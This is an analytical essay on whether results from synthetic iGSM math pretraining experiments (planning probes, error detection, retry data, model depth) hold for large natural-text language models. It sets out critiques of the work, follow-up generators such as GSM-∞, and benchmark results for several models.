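# Do findings from synthetic math pretraining hold for real language models?

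## The synthetic experiments and the question of transfer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers and let each position draw on earlier positions. Developers first pretrain the network from random weights on an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, books and code. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank additions to them.

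A language model usually writes out its steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers a math problem. These steps are easy to check, but it is much harder to see what happens inside the network before the first one appears. For that, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to test whether they encode a given fact. If a probe can tell from the activations alone that some quantity will matter ten lines later, the activations contain that information. But a strong enough probe could work out the fact by itself, which would prove nothing about the network, so careful studies run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

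In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (July 2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues, from Meta and two universities, applied these tools to small transformers trained only on math problems generated by a program. In Part 2.2, published a month later, they tested whether such networks register their own mistakes and whether training can teach them to correct those mistakes. Both papers present their results as findings about "language models", but whether the results hold for a large model pretrained on natural text is a separate and harder question.

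### Why generate the problems at all

The obvious way to study how language models solve word problems is to download a good model and try it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. A typical item concerns Betty, who wants a wallet that costs 100 and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 and her grandparents give twice that. How much more does she need? (Five.)

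Ye and colleagues see two obstacles. They call the pretraining data "a pile of mess", and outsiders do not know what went into it. A right answer might therefore come from reasoning, or from having seen the same problem, perhaps with other numbers, in the training text. Training from scratch on GSM8K alone would remove that doubt, but the second obstacle is that its roughly 7,500 training problems are far too few. GPT-4 can write variations, but these would probably cluster around the originals' solution patterns, which number at most about 8,000.

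The experiments therefore use a synthetic universe, a world of program-generated training text whose every rule the experimenter knows and controls. Contamination is no longer a concern, and the supply of problems is unlimited. The program also determines which quantities a problem requires, so it can automatically label the right answer for every probe and find the first wrong step in any solution. The work on mistakes relied heavily on this because it needed wrong steps paired with corrections that were certain to be right. Ye and colleagues did not trust GPT-4 to supply either. In one of their trials, GPT-4o left an error uncorrected even after prompts that identified the faulty line.

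### How iGSM builds a problem

The generator, iGSM (the "i" stands for infinite), takes its vocabulary from four prepared hierarchies of categories, each with four layers. One hierarchy runs from School to Classroom, Backpack and Stationery, and another from Zoo to Enclosure, Animal and Bone. Every layer holds about 100 named items, so Classroom includes Dance Studio and Film Studio. For each problem, the program picks one hierarchy, two to four neighbouring layers of it, and two to four items per layer.

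Next the program links items in adjacent layers into a structure graph, which determines which items can contain which others. A link from Film Studio to Messenger Backpack creates a parameter, the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. (The numbers inside a network are often called parameters too, but here they are called weights.) A parameter on a link is an instance parameter, and the program can give it a value. Totals across links, such as all the backpacks in Central High, are abstract parameters. No sentence in the problem defines them, so a solver has to work them out from which items contain which others.

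The dependency graph then specifies which parameters are used to compute which others. The program selects a set of parameters, called the necessary parameters, and makes one of them the question. It orders the rest backwards from the question, adding arrows where needed so that every one contributes to the answer. Each instance parameter can depend on up to four things, one of which may be a random number. The program then adds more arrows until the solution takes exactly the intended number of arithmetic operations. A parameter with *t* incoming arrows takes max(1, *t* − 1) operations to compute, and the sum over all necessary parameters is the problem's operation count, or op, which is the measure of reasoning length.

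The program then adds distractors, the remaining instance parameters, which are irrelevant to the question. If distractors could depend on anything already in the graph, most of them would become computable only after the quantities that matter, and this might reveal which parameters are distractors. So half the time the program lets a distractor depend only on random numbers and other distractors restricted in the same way.

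The program turns the graph into English with a crude template. Each instance parameter gets one sentence, which begins "The number of each X's Y equals" and ends with a number, a sum, a difference or a multiple. The program shuffles the sentences, so their order gives no hint of the order of the solution. The question goes at the end or, in a variant, at the beginning.

Finally, the program writes the solution that the network will train on. The solution covers only the necessary parameters, in an order where every input comes before the step that uses it. Each step assigns the parameter a random letter and then computes it, two terms at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. A small network can memorise the addition and multiplication tables for 23 numbers, so when it fails, it is probably not because of bad arithmetic. Ye, Xu and colleagues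 (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, the conference edition of Part 2.1, add that their conclusions also hold with a modulus of 2003. The generator also leaves out common sense, such as the knowledge that a burning candle gets shorter. How much of an ordinary word problem remains after these simplifications is disputed.

### Central High's backpacks

The paper's easy example has six sentences and ends with the question "How many Backpack [sic] does Central High have?" The problem involves eight quantities, six stated in sentences and two left implicit. The table lists them in the order of the published solution, with the distractors last.

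| Quantity | What determines it | Step | Value (mod 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance Studio's School Daypack | given as 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Film Studio's Messenger Backpack | given as 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Central High's Film Studio | sum of the two quantities above | 3 | 17 + 13 = 30, so 7 |
| Film Studio's School Daypack | 12 more than the sum of Film Studio's Messenger Backpack and Central High's Film Studio | 4 | 13 + 7 = 20; 12 + 20 = 32, so 9 |
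| Film Studio's Backpack | no sentence; total of both kinds of backpack in a film studio | 5 | 9 + 13 = 22 |
| Central High's Backpack | no sentence; film studios times backpacks in each | 6 | 7 × 22 = 154, so 16 |
| Riverview High's Film Studio | 5 times the sum of Film Studio's Backpack and Dance Studio's School Daypack | not needed | |
| Riverview High's Dance Studio | sum of four quantities, one of them Central High's Backpack | not needed | |

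The answer is 16. Step 4 takes two operations and every other step takes one, so the operation count is seven.

Step 5 depends on knowing that school daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks. The problem doesn't state this, so the network has to learn it from regularities across many problems. Step 6 depends on Central High having no dance studios. The problem never mentions any, and unmentioned quantities are zero by convention.

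The distractors make the example useful for studying planning. After step 5, the number of film studios at Riverview High can also be computed, since 5 × (22 + 17) is 195, which leaves a remainder of 11. A solver that computed everything it could might write that line before reaching the answer. The training solutions never contain such a line, so a network that imitates them well has to distinguish the useful quantity from the useless one before it writes. The number of dance studios at Riverview High can't be computed early, because it depends on the answer. Harder problems have many more distractors. The paper's example with 21 operations has 26 sentences, 11 of which are irrelevant.

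### The models and the splits

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design with 12 layers, 12 attention heads and about 100 million weights. Ye and colleagues changed only how it marks token positions, replacing the original scheme with rotary position encoding, a newer method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. A network of the same size built on Meta's Llama design performed about as well. To study depth, the researchers also trained versions with 4 to 20 layers.

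The problems come in two families, medium and hard. Medium problems have at most 20 instance parameters and need at most 15 operations in training and 23 in testing. For hard problems, the limits are 28 parameters, 21 operations in training and 32 in testing. The test problems need more operations than any training problem but have a similar number of tokens, so solving them shows that a model can handle longer reasoning.

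A further test, called "reask" in the paper, keeps the problem text but resamples the question so that it asks for a different quantity. The generator builds every problem around its question, so changing the question afterwards also produces a different mix of solution lengths and distractors from the one in training.

The program generated new problems throughout training instead of drawing on a fixed data set. The published settings imply roughly 39 billion training tokens for the medium family and 52 billion for the hard one. To keep test problems out of training, the researchers reduced each solution to a template by removing names and numbers, then used a hash of the template to assign the problem to training or testing, so the two sets share no templates. They estimate at least 7 billion templates at 15 operations and 90 trillion at 21, many more than 100 million weights could store.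 To score each condition, a parser checked every solution step and the final number on 4,096 problems.

### What the papers report, and where

Part 2.1 reports that the network's activations encode which parameters the answer requires before the first solution step, and that the written solutions almost never compute any others. It also reports that networks with more layers solve longer problems than shallower networks of equal or even larger size. Part 2.2 reports that a network pretrained only on correct solutions often has an internal signal that the step it has just begun is wrong, but that it must be pretrained on retry data to replace wrong steps with right ones. Retry data consists of solutions with wrong steps, each followed at once by a signal to go back and then by the correct step. LoRA fine-tuning on the same data was not an adequate substitute for this pretraining.

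Parts 2.1 and 2.2 both appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, but the proceedings contain them only as "extended abstracts". The short form of Part 2.1 gives Results 1 to 3, which cover the generator, the accuracies and the finding that solutions are as short as possible. Ye and colleagues omit the technical details of Results 4 to 8, which cover the probes, the explanation of mistakes and the experiments on depth, and refer readers to the full paper. In the short form of Part 2.2, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) omit the details of Results 7 and 8, which cover LoRA fine-tuning and an easy method of inserting fake mistakes. The authors state that the full versions went through the conference's review and that they chose the short form in keeping with a custom among theorists. Someone who reads only the proceedings will find the claims about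 internal planning and depth without the evidence for them, which is in the full papers of 2024.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The iGSM experiments are extremely well controlled, but control does not establish external validity, the degree to which a result holds for models, data and conditions other than those of the experiment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this gap and "refrain from overstating that our findings directly apply to foundation models like GPT-4", or to harder mathematics. Their conclusion is bolder. When tried on iGSM problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also computed quantities that were irrelevant or not yet computable, and they take this as confirmation that their findings connect to practice. This confirmation is weak because they could not probe those models, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

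A good deal of confusion goes away once three kinds of claim are kept apart.

One clear success is enough to show that a transformer *can* do something. The iGSM networks show that a 12-layer transformer can separate needed from unneeded quantities before it writes. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, denies that a network trained on such text is a language model of any kind. Yet in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) allows that whatever this system does, "an LLM might be able to do it". Showing that an LLM can do it takes only one natural-text model, meaning one pretrained mainly on text from the web, books and code. Researchers could give an open model, whose weights anyone can download, word problems that include unneeded quantities, and train a probe on its activations at the last token of the question. If the probe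 picks out the necessary quantities far better than the same probe does on an untrained copy, then at least one natural-text model can separate them too. A failure would show little, because another model might succeed.

A claim that language models do something is about the models people use and the problems people give them. Results from one model can't support it, and neither can results from a model that researchers first fine-tuned on iGSM, since the fine-tuning may have caused the behaviour. For error detection, the relevant evidence would come from several families of open models, at several sizes, solving ordinary GSM8K problems in their usual way, with probes used to test for a signal of error at the steps where they go wrong. If most of the models had the signal, the general claim would be reasonably well supported. A family that lacked it would narrow the claim.

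Advice to developers needs a different kind of evidence, a comparison with the alternatives. In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues "strongly discourage" using fine-tuning to teach error correction and recommend putting mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data, although they doubt that any commercial developer will use iGSM data directly. A fair test would pretrain two models on the same natural text for the same number of tokens, mixing retry data into the pretraining of only one and fine-tuning the other on it afterwards. The advice holds up if the model pretrained with retry data does clearly better on ordinary problems and no worse at everything else.

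Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Part 2.2 starts from the conjecture that natural text contains very few immediate corrections, because people delete their mistakes before they publish. If ordinary pretraining data already contains enough corrections, adding retry data could fail to help developers even if transformers can learn to correct themselves and large models do. Retry data might also raise accuracy in a large model even if the internal error signal found in the small models never appears there.

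## How the generated problems differ from natural text

One problem from GSM8K and one from iGSM, each about five steps long, show most of the differences. In the GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. In the afternoon she sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? She got 50 gallons this morning, for a total of 200, so she sold 176 gallons for $616.

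The iGSM problem is about manatees. One sentence reads "The number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum." (The ileum is part of the gut.) The other sentences state that each manatee has 18 ilea and as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and, as a distractor, that each estuary has two walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. It has 21 manatees with 39 organs each, which is 819 organs in ordinary arithmetic, but the answer is 14 because the problem uses arithmetic modulo 23. This problem also has an operation count of five, but one of the five operations only reads off a number and another only copies one, so iGSM's counts are higher than a count of just the sums and products would be.

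In an August 2024 review, Davis argues that the generated problems are nonsense, that a collection of them is uniform, and that a transformer trained only on them is not a language model. Most of the differences he lists are real, and the researchers introduced several on purpose. But these differences don't all distort the same findings, or in the same direction.

### A single sentence form

Every sentence of an iGSM problem comes from the same crude template. Davis calls the results gibberish and points out that fixing the plurals wouldn't be enough. Since a program that writes grammatical and sensible sentences is feasible, he concludes that iGSM's authors didn't care.

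The bad grammar probably does little harm to networks that have never seen any other kind, but the regularity matters more. Each quantity in iGSM has exactly one name, repeated letter for letter, so a network can trace most dependencies by matching names. In ordinary prose the same milk may be "68 gallons", "some gallons of milk" or "it". The same network would therefore probably score lower on ordinary prose, both on the probes for planning and in accuracy on long problems. Matching names isn't quite enough even in iGSM, because no sentence states totals such as the number of a manatee's organs.

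The template's wording makes problems harder for a model pretrained on natural text. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a related generator to test large models. They found that possessives such as "South Zoo's Penguin" can mislead the models, so they changed the phrase to "Penguin in South Zoo". A large model that fails on raw iGSM text may be misreading the English, so such tests can understate its reasoning ability.

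### Arithmetic modulo 23

Ye and colleagues used modular arithmetic to keep calculation from interfering with reasoning. They note that even GPT-4 can get 3 × (4 + 10) + 12 × (5 + 6) wrong without a calculator, and that a modern system can use one. Davis agrees that the size of the numbers is a serious concern, since 21 random operations on ordinary integers would fairly often produce ten-digit numbers. But he suggests a simpler remedy, giving every quantity a plausible value between 1 and 50 and then writing relations that fit. Under the modulus, if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. The problems also can't include questions about who has more, because remainders have no order that fits with addition and multiplication.

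A network that has memorised the 1,587 possible additions, subtractions and multiplications will make almost all its mistakes by choosing the wrong quantity or computing one too early. This makes the problems suitable for studying planning, but they can't support a general claim about error detection. Models trained on natural text make these mistakes and arithmetic ones, and a signal that detects badly chosen quantities may not detect a slip in long multiplication.

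The modulus also makes it easier to get the right answer without valid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, retrained the 12-layer network on medium iGSM problems and checked answers and solutions separately. Because anything multiplied by zero is zero, about 15% of the problems have the answer 0, so always answering 0 would be right more often than guessing at random, which is right about 4% of the time. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the network's 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid solution. In 234 of those, a wrongly chosen quantity happened to lead to the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. This doesn't affect the accuracies in Ye and colleagues' paper, because their parser checks every step, but a test that scores only the final number will overstate ability.

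### Problems in which nothing happens

GSM8K problems are short stories that take common sense to solve. In one, Mrs. Lim sells milk, and the solver has to know without being told that she then has less milk and more money. The solver also has to see that "twice a day" doesn't call for doubling anything. Davis considers this need for common sense a deeper difference from the generated problems than the wording. Ye and colleagues deliberately left it out of the generated problems so that they could study how a network handles dependencies between quantities without that added difficulty.

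That is a reasonable way to isolate one skill, but it narrows what "planning" can mean. In iGSM, the text and the hierarchy fix the full set of quantities, and planning means choosing among them. Mrs. Lim's problem requires the solver to realise that the amount of milk sold is a quantity in the problem. A network could be good at choosing quantities but bad at identifying them, so the planning result may overstate how well models plan ordinary problems. A story can also make planning easier. If someone sells milk, the question will probably be about money, and a model trained on natural text might predict this before it reaches the question. iGSM can't reveal this kind of planning.

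iGSM removes common sense and hard arithmetic, so nearly all the hidden work that remains is tracing chains of dependencies, and any benefit from extra layers is easy to see. Ordinary problems rarely have long chains. Zhou and colleagues estimate that GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems need between 2 and 12 operations, mostly three or four, and that only 26 need exactly eight. The hard iGSM tests go up to 32. Even allowing for iGSM's generous counting of operations, depth may matter less for grade-school math than the synthetic results suggest.

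iGSM looks harder than natural problem sets in one respect, because it includes distracting facts by design. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* that most natural problem sets contain only the necessary information, and that popular models do much worse when distracting facts are added. But the medium family of iGSM has a cap of 20 instance parameters, which leaves little room for distractors in long problems. Puduppully and colleagues counted an average of 2.7 unneeded statements per problem at 15 operations and 1.4 at 23. Half of the problems with 20 operations had none. A network can't write an unnecessary step about a stated quantity when every statement is needed, however badly it plans, so the near-perfect record on the longest medium problems is weaker evidence of planning than it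 looks.

### Solutions with only the necessary steps

Ye and colleagues trained their networks on shortest solutions because textbook solutions look like that. In these solutions, the name of a necessary quantity always follows the word "Define", so training a network to predict the next token directly rewards identifying which quantities are necessary. Their main finding is therefore not very surprising: the network writes only necessary steps, and a probe detects the relevant information inside it.

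Puduppully and colleagues tested how much depends on this reward. They trained one network on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, in a random workable order. At 15 operations, only 40% of its solutions contained no unneeded quantity, compared with 99.9% for the network trained in the standard way. Even the 40% overstates how often the network left out unneeded quantities, because 38% of the problems had none to leave out. So the network learns conciseness from its training text rather than from the demands of the task.

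A second network was trained on a mixture of 90% exhaustive and 10% shortest solutions. If it had reproduced the mixture, about 44% of its solutions would have had no unneeded quantities (the 38% with nothing to leave out and a tenth of the rest). In fact, 74% had none. Part of the gap may come from greedy decoding, in which the network always writes its most likely next token. Still, a small share of concise solutions seems to have a large effect, which is mildly encouraging for natural-text models, whose training data mixes concise and rambling solutions.

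The position of the question may also make the network seem more capable than it is. In training, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, on which only distractors can depend. A network that simply computed each quantity along the main chain would therefore look the same as one that had worked out what the question required. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a random quantity instead, the share of correct solutions with an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and nearly all the extra quantities lay on the way to the original end point. Their conclusion that conciseness fails once the question moves seems too strong, since 96% of the correct solutions still had no unneeded quantities, but the network is clearly biased toward continuing to the original end point.

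### Clean solutions, one task and endless examples

Every training solution in Part 2.1 is correct, whereas web text includes mistakes and people quoting and arguing about them. A network trained only on correct solutions first encounters a wrong step when it generates one, so the internal signal of error that Part 2.2 reports could partly be a reaction to unfamiliar text. The signal might be weaker in a model trained on plenty of bad math. The clean text also exaggerates the difference between training with and without retry data, because a network that has never been trained on corrections has more to gain from retry data than a model whose ordinary training text already includes some.

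Clean training text seems to matter less for getting the answer right. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening of every training solution, about a fifth of its tokens, and left the rest intact. The network never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered 98.5% of problems with 15 operations correctly, against 98.8% for a network trained on clean text. When the scrambled part grew to 29% of the tokens, accuracy fell to 75%. However, scrambled text is easier to ignore than a plausible mistake.

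The iGSM networks also use all of their roughly 100 million weights for one kind of problem, whereas a natural-text model of that size would have to store facts, grammar and much else. Their results therefore overstate what a natural-text model of the same size could do. They may also understate how well fine-tuning works, because LoRA adds little to a network and in Part 2.2 it had only one narrow skill to build on. A large model trained on text that includes edited drafts and debugging sessions could perhaps learn to correct itself with much less fine-tuning.

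An experiment with reinforcement learning (training on a model's own attempts, with rewards for good ones) suggests that a skill learned in one narrow setting may also fail to transfer to others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained networks of 100 million weights on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. They added a varying share of two-operation problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school, and then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of both settings, at all lengths. The skill did not carry over to the second setting when that setting made up none, or only 0.1%, of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the network could solve even 20-operation problems there. Both settings used the same kind of underlying graph, so a change of vocabulary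 was enough to block the skill in a network this small. Success on iGSM, which uses four hierarchies, is therefore poor evidence of success on GSM8K, which has problems about birthday parties and bakeries. However, a web-sized corpus could easily supply the 1% that was enough here.

Finally, the networks never run out of new problems, which is why Davis could find no figure for the size of the training set. Ye and colleagues did not investigate how few examples would be enough. They claim that a network can learn to plan without being taught if it has "abundant data". Math makes up a tiny fraction of ordinary pretraining text, as they note, so the ability could appear much later in a model trained on natural text, or only in a weaker form.

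### Two meanings of "diverse"

Ye and colleagues call their data highly diverse, and Davis replies that this is the reverse of the truth. They are counting different things.

A solution template is a solution without its names and numbers. Two solutions share a template only if their steps compute the same types of quantity (instance or abstract) and depend on one another in the same way. The paper estimates the number of templates using the birthday paradox, by which repeats start to appear in a random sample when its size is near the square root of the number of possibilities. Its lower bound for problems with 15 operations is 7 billion templates. If these were equally likely, a sample of about 100,000 problems would have an even chance of containing a repeat.

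Davis uses the same number to estimate the average number of choices per operation, or branching factor. If 15 operations allow 7 billion templates, the branching factor is the fifteenth root of 7 billion, about 4.5. Davis gives it as about 3.9, which is the fifteenth root of about 0.7 billion, but the error doesn't affect his argument. For 90 trillion templates and 21 operations it is 4.6, so longer problems offer hardly any more choice per step. For contrast, he estimates that English has more than 10^50 meaningful sentences of 15 words, which works out at over 2,000 choices per word.

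This contrast is somewhat unfair, because the templates omit names and numbers while the English sentences keep all their words. But a low branching factor can still produce a huge number of templates, since 4.5 to the 15th power is in the billions. The paper's template count far exceeds the number of weights, so the network can't have stored a list of solution patterns and must be assembling solutions from parts. Davis's figure shows that there are few kinds of parts, so a network that has mastered a handful of moves and a way to chain them can cover all 7 billion templates. That may well count as reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the network could handle new kinds of sentences or situations, and diversity of that kind matters more for transfer.

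The best evidence that the networks learned more than patterns is their accuracy on problems longer than any in training, but these figures are less reliable than the count of templates. Puduppully and colleagues followed the published recipe and scored solutions by the same strict standard. At 15 operations, their accuracy was 98.3%, close to the 99.1% that Ye and colleagues report. At 23 operations, it was 39.7%, compared with 76.8% in the original, and doubling the training raised it only to 41.3%. The network still solves many of the longer problems, but how many apparently depends on details that the recipe leaves out.

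More varied words don't always make better training data, however. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on web text, on text written by a language model, and on mixtures. Raw web text covered the widest range of words and had the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, yet it didn't produce the best models. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of two-thirds web text and one-third rephrased web text reached the same loss (a measure of prediction error) five to ten times faster than web text alone. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. The test texts were ordinary English without math or code, so these results provide little evidence about reasoning. They do suggest that generated text works better as a supplement to natural text than as a replacement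 for it, whereas the iGSM networks were trained on generated text alone.

### Is it a language model?

Davis defines a large language model as a transformer trained on a very large body of highly diverse text. He writes that the iGSM network was trained on text with a vocabulary of a few hundred words and about half a dozen sentence structures. In his view, its abilities are hardly closer to GPT-2's than were those of the k-gram models of the 1990s, which predicted each word from counts of short word sequences. He argues that the distinction matters because the training set shapes a system's behaviour at least as much as the architecture does.

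A few hundred words is too low an estimate, because the four hierarchies contain about 1,600 item names. The iGSM network is also a language model by the usual definition, since it predicts the next token of a text, and it handles dependencies that span a whole page, which no k-gram model can do. Davis's underlying point still holds. GPT-2 small and the iGSM network have nearly the same architecture but very different abilities, almost entirely because of their training text. Any finding that could depend on the training text, as nearly all could, needs a separate test on models trained on natural text.

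### More natural generators

Ye and colleagues anticipated the objection that iGSM looks nothing like real pretraining data. They suggest that an existing model such as Llama-3 could rewrite the problems in more natural prose "while keeping the logical chains". Davis thinks a language model isn't needed for this, since an ordinary program could write idiomatic and plausible problems with numbers below 100. Several groups have since taken one approach or the other.

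GSM-∞ stays closest to iGSM. Zhou and colleagues kept the graphs and the split between instance and abstract parameters, but dropped the modulus, added division and reworded the problems. The problems have three themes (animals in zoos, teachers in schools, and awards at film festivals) and avoid real places and people so that outside knowledge can't interfere. They also give different kinds of quantity a common unit, so a sentence can set the number of penguins in a zoo equal to the average number of young per penguin.

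No iGSM problem gives a total and asks for one of its parts, so solutions run from the details to the total. Zhou and colleagues added a reverse mode that hides some of the details and reveals the total, so the solver has to subtract or divide. On problems of medium difficulty, 17 of the 18 large models they tested did worse in reverse. Ye and colleagues found planning on forward problems, so their result may overstate what a network can do when it has to work backwards from a total.

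Other generators change only the wording. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes problems built on similar graphs but written in shorter, more readable sentences, in which the number of one kind of market is one more than the number of another. These sentences are just as uniform. *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation* (Zhang, 2024) adds variety by having GPT-4 write many templates, from which a program produced more than 7 million grade-school problems. This addresses Davis's complaint about wording but gives up some of iGSM's control, because GPT-4's tendencies determine which kinds of problems occur.

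*The Imitation Game* (2026) comes closest to the rewriting that Ye and colleagues proposed, but it starts from programming exercises instead of iGSM problems. A language model receives an exercise and a suitable passage from a collection of educational web pages, and turns the exercise into a realistic exam question set in the passage's context. The prompt requires the model to remove all traces of programming and keep the mathematical structure and decision rules the same, but it can't guarantee that the model will do so. If the model drops or changes one relation, the original solution becomes wrong, and so do any probe labels that came with it. iGSM's labels are certain because no language model writes or edits the text.

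None of these projects has rewritten iGSM's own problems in natural prose and repeated the original experiments on them. This would be a fairly easy way to test several of the suspected distortions, since the graphs, solutions and networks could stay the same while only the wording changed. If the probes still identified the necessary quantities before the first step, the single sentence form could not be the reason for the planning result. If their accuracy dropped sharply, that would be the first direct evidence for Davis's objection to the language.

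## Large natural-text models on the synthetic problems

Researchers can also test in the opposite direction by giving the synthetic problems, unchanged, to a large natural-text model. This is easier because it requires no training or access to the model's weights, but it measures only what the model writes, so researchers have to infer what happens inside.

### GPT-4 in 2024

Ye and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading models at the time, and tried to remove every obstacle except the reasoning. They replaced arithmetic modulo 23 with arithmetic modulo 5 and added a few sample calculations. They used a single hierarchy with four items per layer and explained in a background paragraph which items contain which others. They also included five solved problems in each prompt.

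The models tried 30 problems at each length from 2 to 20 operations. Always answering 0 would be right about 32% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did little better than that from 9 operations on, as did GPT-4o from 11. The exact length at which each model began to fail is uncertain, because a model that can solve half of all problems of a given length could easily score anywhere between 32% and 68% on a sample of 30. But GPT-4o stayed near 32% at all ten lengths from 11 to 20, a total of 300 problems, so chance doesn't explain its failure on long problems.

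The 12-layer network solved 99% of problems with 15 operations, but it had trained on billions of tokens of such problems, while GPT-4 had seen five examples. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 couldn't learn the task from those five examples. From this result, Ye and colleagues predicted that future models would rely on synthetic math in their pretraining to reason better.

### Longer problems and newer models

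By early 2025, large models were doing much better on GSM-∞, a close relative of iGSM with more natural wording and ordinary arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on it. The table shows results for eight of them on the hardest type of problem, where a quantity can involve three things at once, such as the average number of young per penguin in a zoo. The problems in this test had no distractors.

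| Model | Operations at which accuracy first falls below 50% | Operations at which it first falls below 10% | Average accuracy up to 30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | over 130 | 94% |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94% |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 45 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 30 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 | 22% |

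GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance on iGSM problems with 11 operations, but it stayed above 50% on GSM-∞ until 18 operations, even though a guess there is almost never right. Zhou and colleagues tested a version about six months newer on GSM-∞, which may explain part of the gap. iGSM's odd phrasing and distractors probably explain the rest, so long reasoning probably wasn't the only cause of the 2024 failure on iGSM.

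DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 started from the same pretrained network, but R1 then went through extensive reinforcement learning, which trained it to write long chains of thought. V3's accuracy fell below half on problems with 24 operations, while R1's stayed above half until 100. The longest problems Ye and colleagues gave their own networks had 32 operations. A large model can evidently get much better at long problems with no change to its pretraining, which weakens the forecast that progress would depend on synthetic pretraining data.

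Every model's accuracy still fell as problems got longer. It typically followed an S-shaped curve, staying near 100% on short problems, then dropping steeply and levelling off near zero. Some of this decline may be unrelated to reasoning. On the simplest type of problem, many models wrote so much that they hit the output limit, and Zhou and colleagues had to change the task.

Distractors seem to make models perform much worse. Zhou and colleagues retested ten models on problems padded with distractors to about 8,000 tokens. The models' overall scores, which add up accuracy across all lengths, fell by between 57% and 74%. The padding also made the text much longer, so the irrelevant facts may not account for the whole loss.

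Figures for later models are less detailed. In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included 500 GSM-∞ problems in their long-input tests and gave one average per model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 87%, DeepSeek-V3.1 47%, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, 12%. Reinforcement learning on questions about tables raised Qwen3-32B's score to 23%. The table questions look nothing like GSM-∞ problems, so some of the model's failures must have come from a more general weakness, perhaps in handling long inputs.

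Longer reasoning is still difficult for strong models on other tasks. *LongReasonArena* (2025) is less closely related to the synthetic problems, but it shows a similar effect. GPT-5 scored 84%, 48% and 28% on its three difficulty levels, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 29% and 18%. For both models, accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the expected number of reasoning steps.

### The argument from similar mistakes

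Ye and colleagues link their small networks to models used in practice mainly by showing that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made similar mistakes on iGSM. In the body of the paper, they call this a hint that their findings may apply more broadly, but in the conclusion they call it confirmation.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The iGSM networks sometimes compute unneeded quantities, or compute quantities too early.
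- They do this mostly because of errors in an internal plan, which probes can detect.
- GPT-4 and GPT-4o make the same mistakes.
- Models that make the same mistakes make them for the same reason.

If all four premises were true, GPT-4 would have an internal plan like the small networks' and would fail when that plan goes wrong. The premise about the small networks' plan depends on the probes, which the next two sections cover. Even if that premise holds, the argument has serious problems.

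GPT-4's mistakes and the small networks' are less alike than they sound. On ordinary iGSM questions, the small networks' correct solutions contain practically no unneeded quantities. These appear when the researchers resample the question, and even then the average is below 0.5 per correct solution. GPT-4 wrote unneeded quantities on ordinary questions, in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The answer doesn't depend on unneeded quantities, so computing them can't by itself explain why GPT-4 failed. It is also unclear how often GPT-4 made either mistake, because Ye and colleagues scored only its final answers and gave examples of the mistakes without counting them.

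Computing a quantity too early leads to wrong answers, but almost any solver that fails on iGSM will do it. The researchers deliberately removed hard arithmetic and most of the variety in wording, so a solver only has to choose quantities and compute them from the right inputs. A model that fails must fail at one of these steps. Even a program that chose quantities at random would compute some that were unneeded and some whose inputs weren't yet known. These mistakes therefore don't show whether a model has a faulty plan or no plan.

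The premise that the same mistake has the same cause is the weakest of the four. GPT-4's training text presumably included many solutions that show more working than necessary, and computing every available quantity is sensible when extra lines aren't penalized. The network that Puduppully and colleagues trained on exhaustive solutions wrote unneeded quantities for this reason. GPT-4 may also have computed quantities too early because it lost track of a name among dozens of nearly identical phrases. Ye and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they couldn't inspect its activations.

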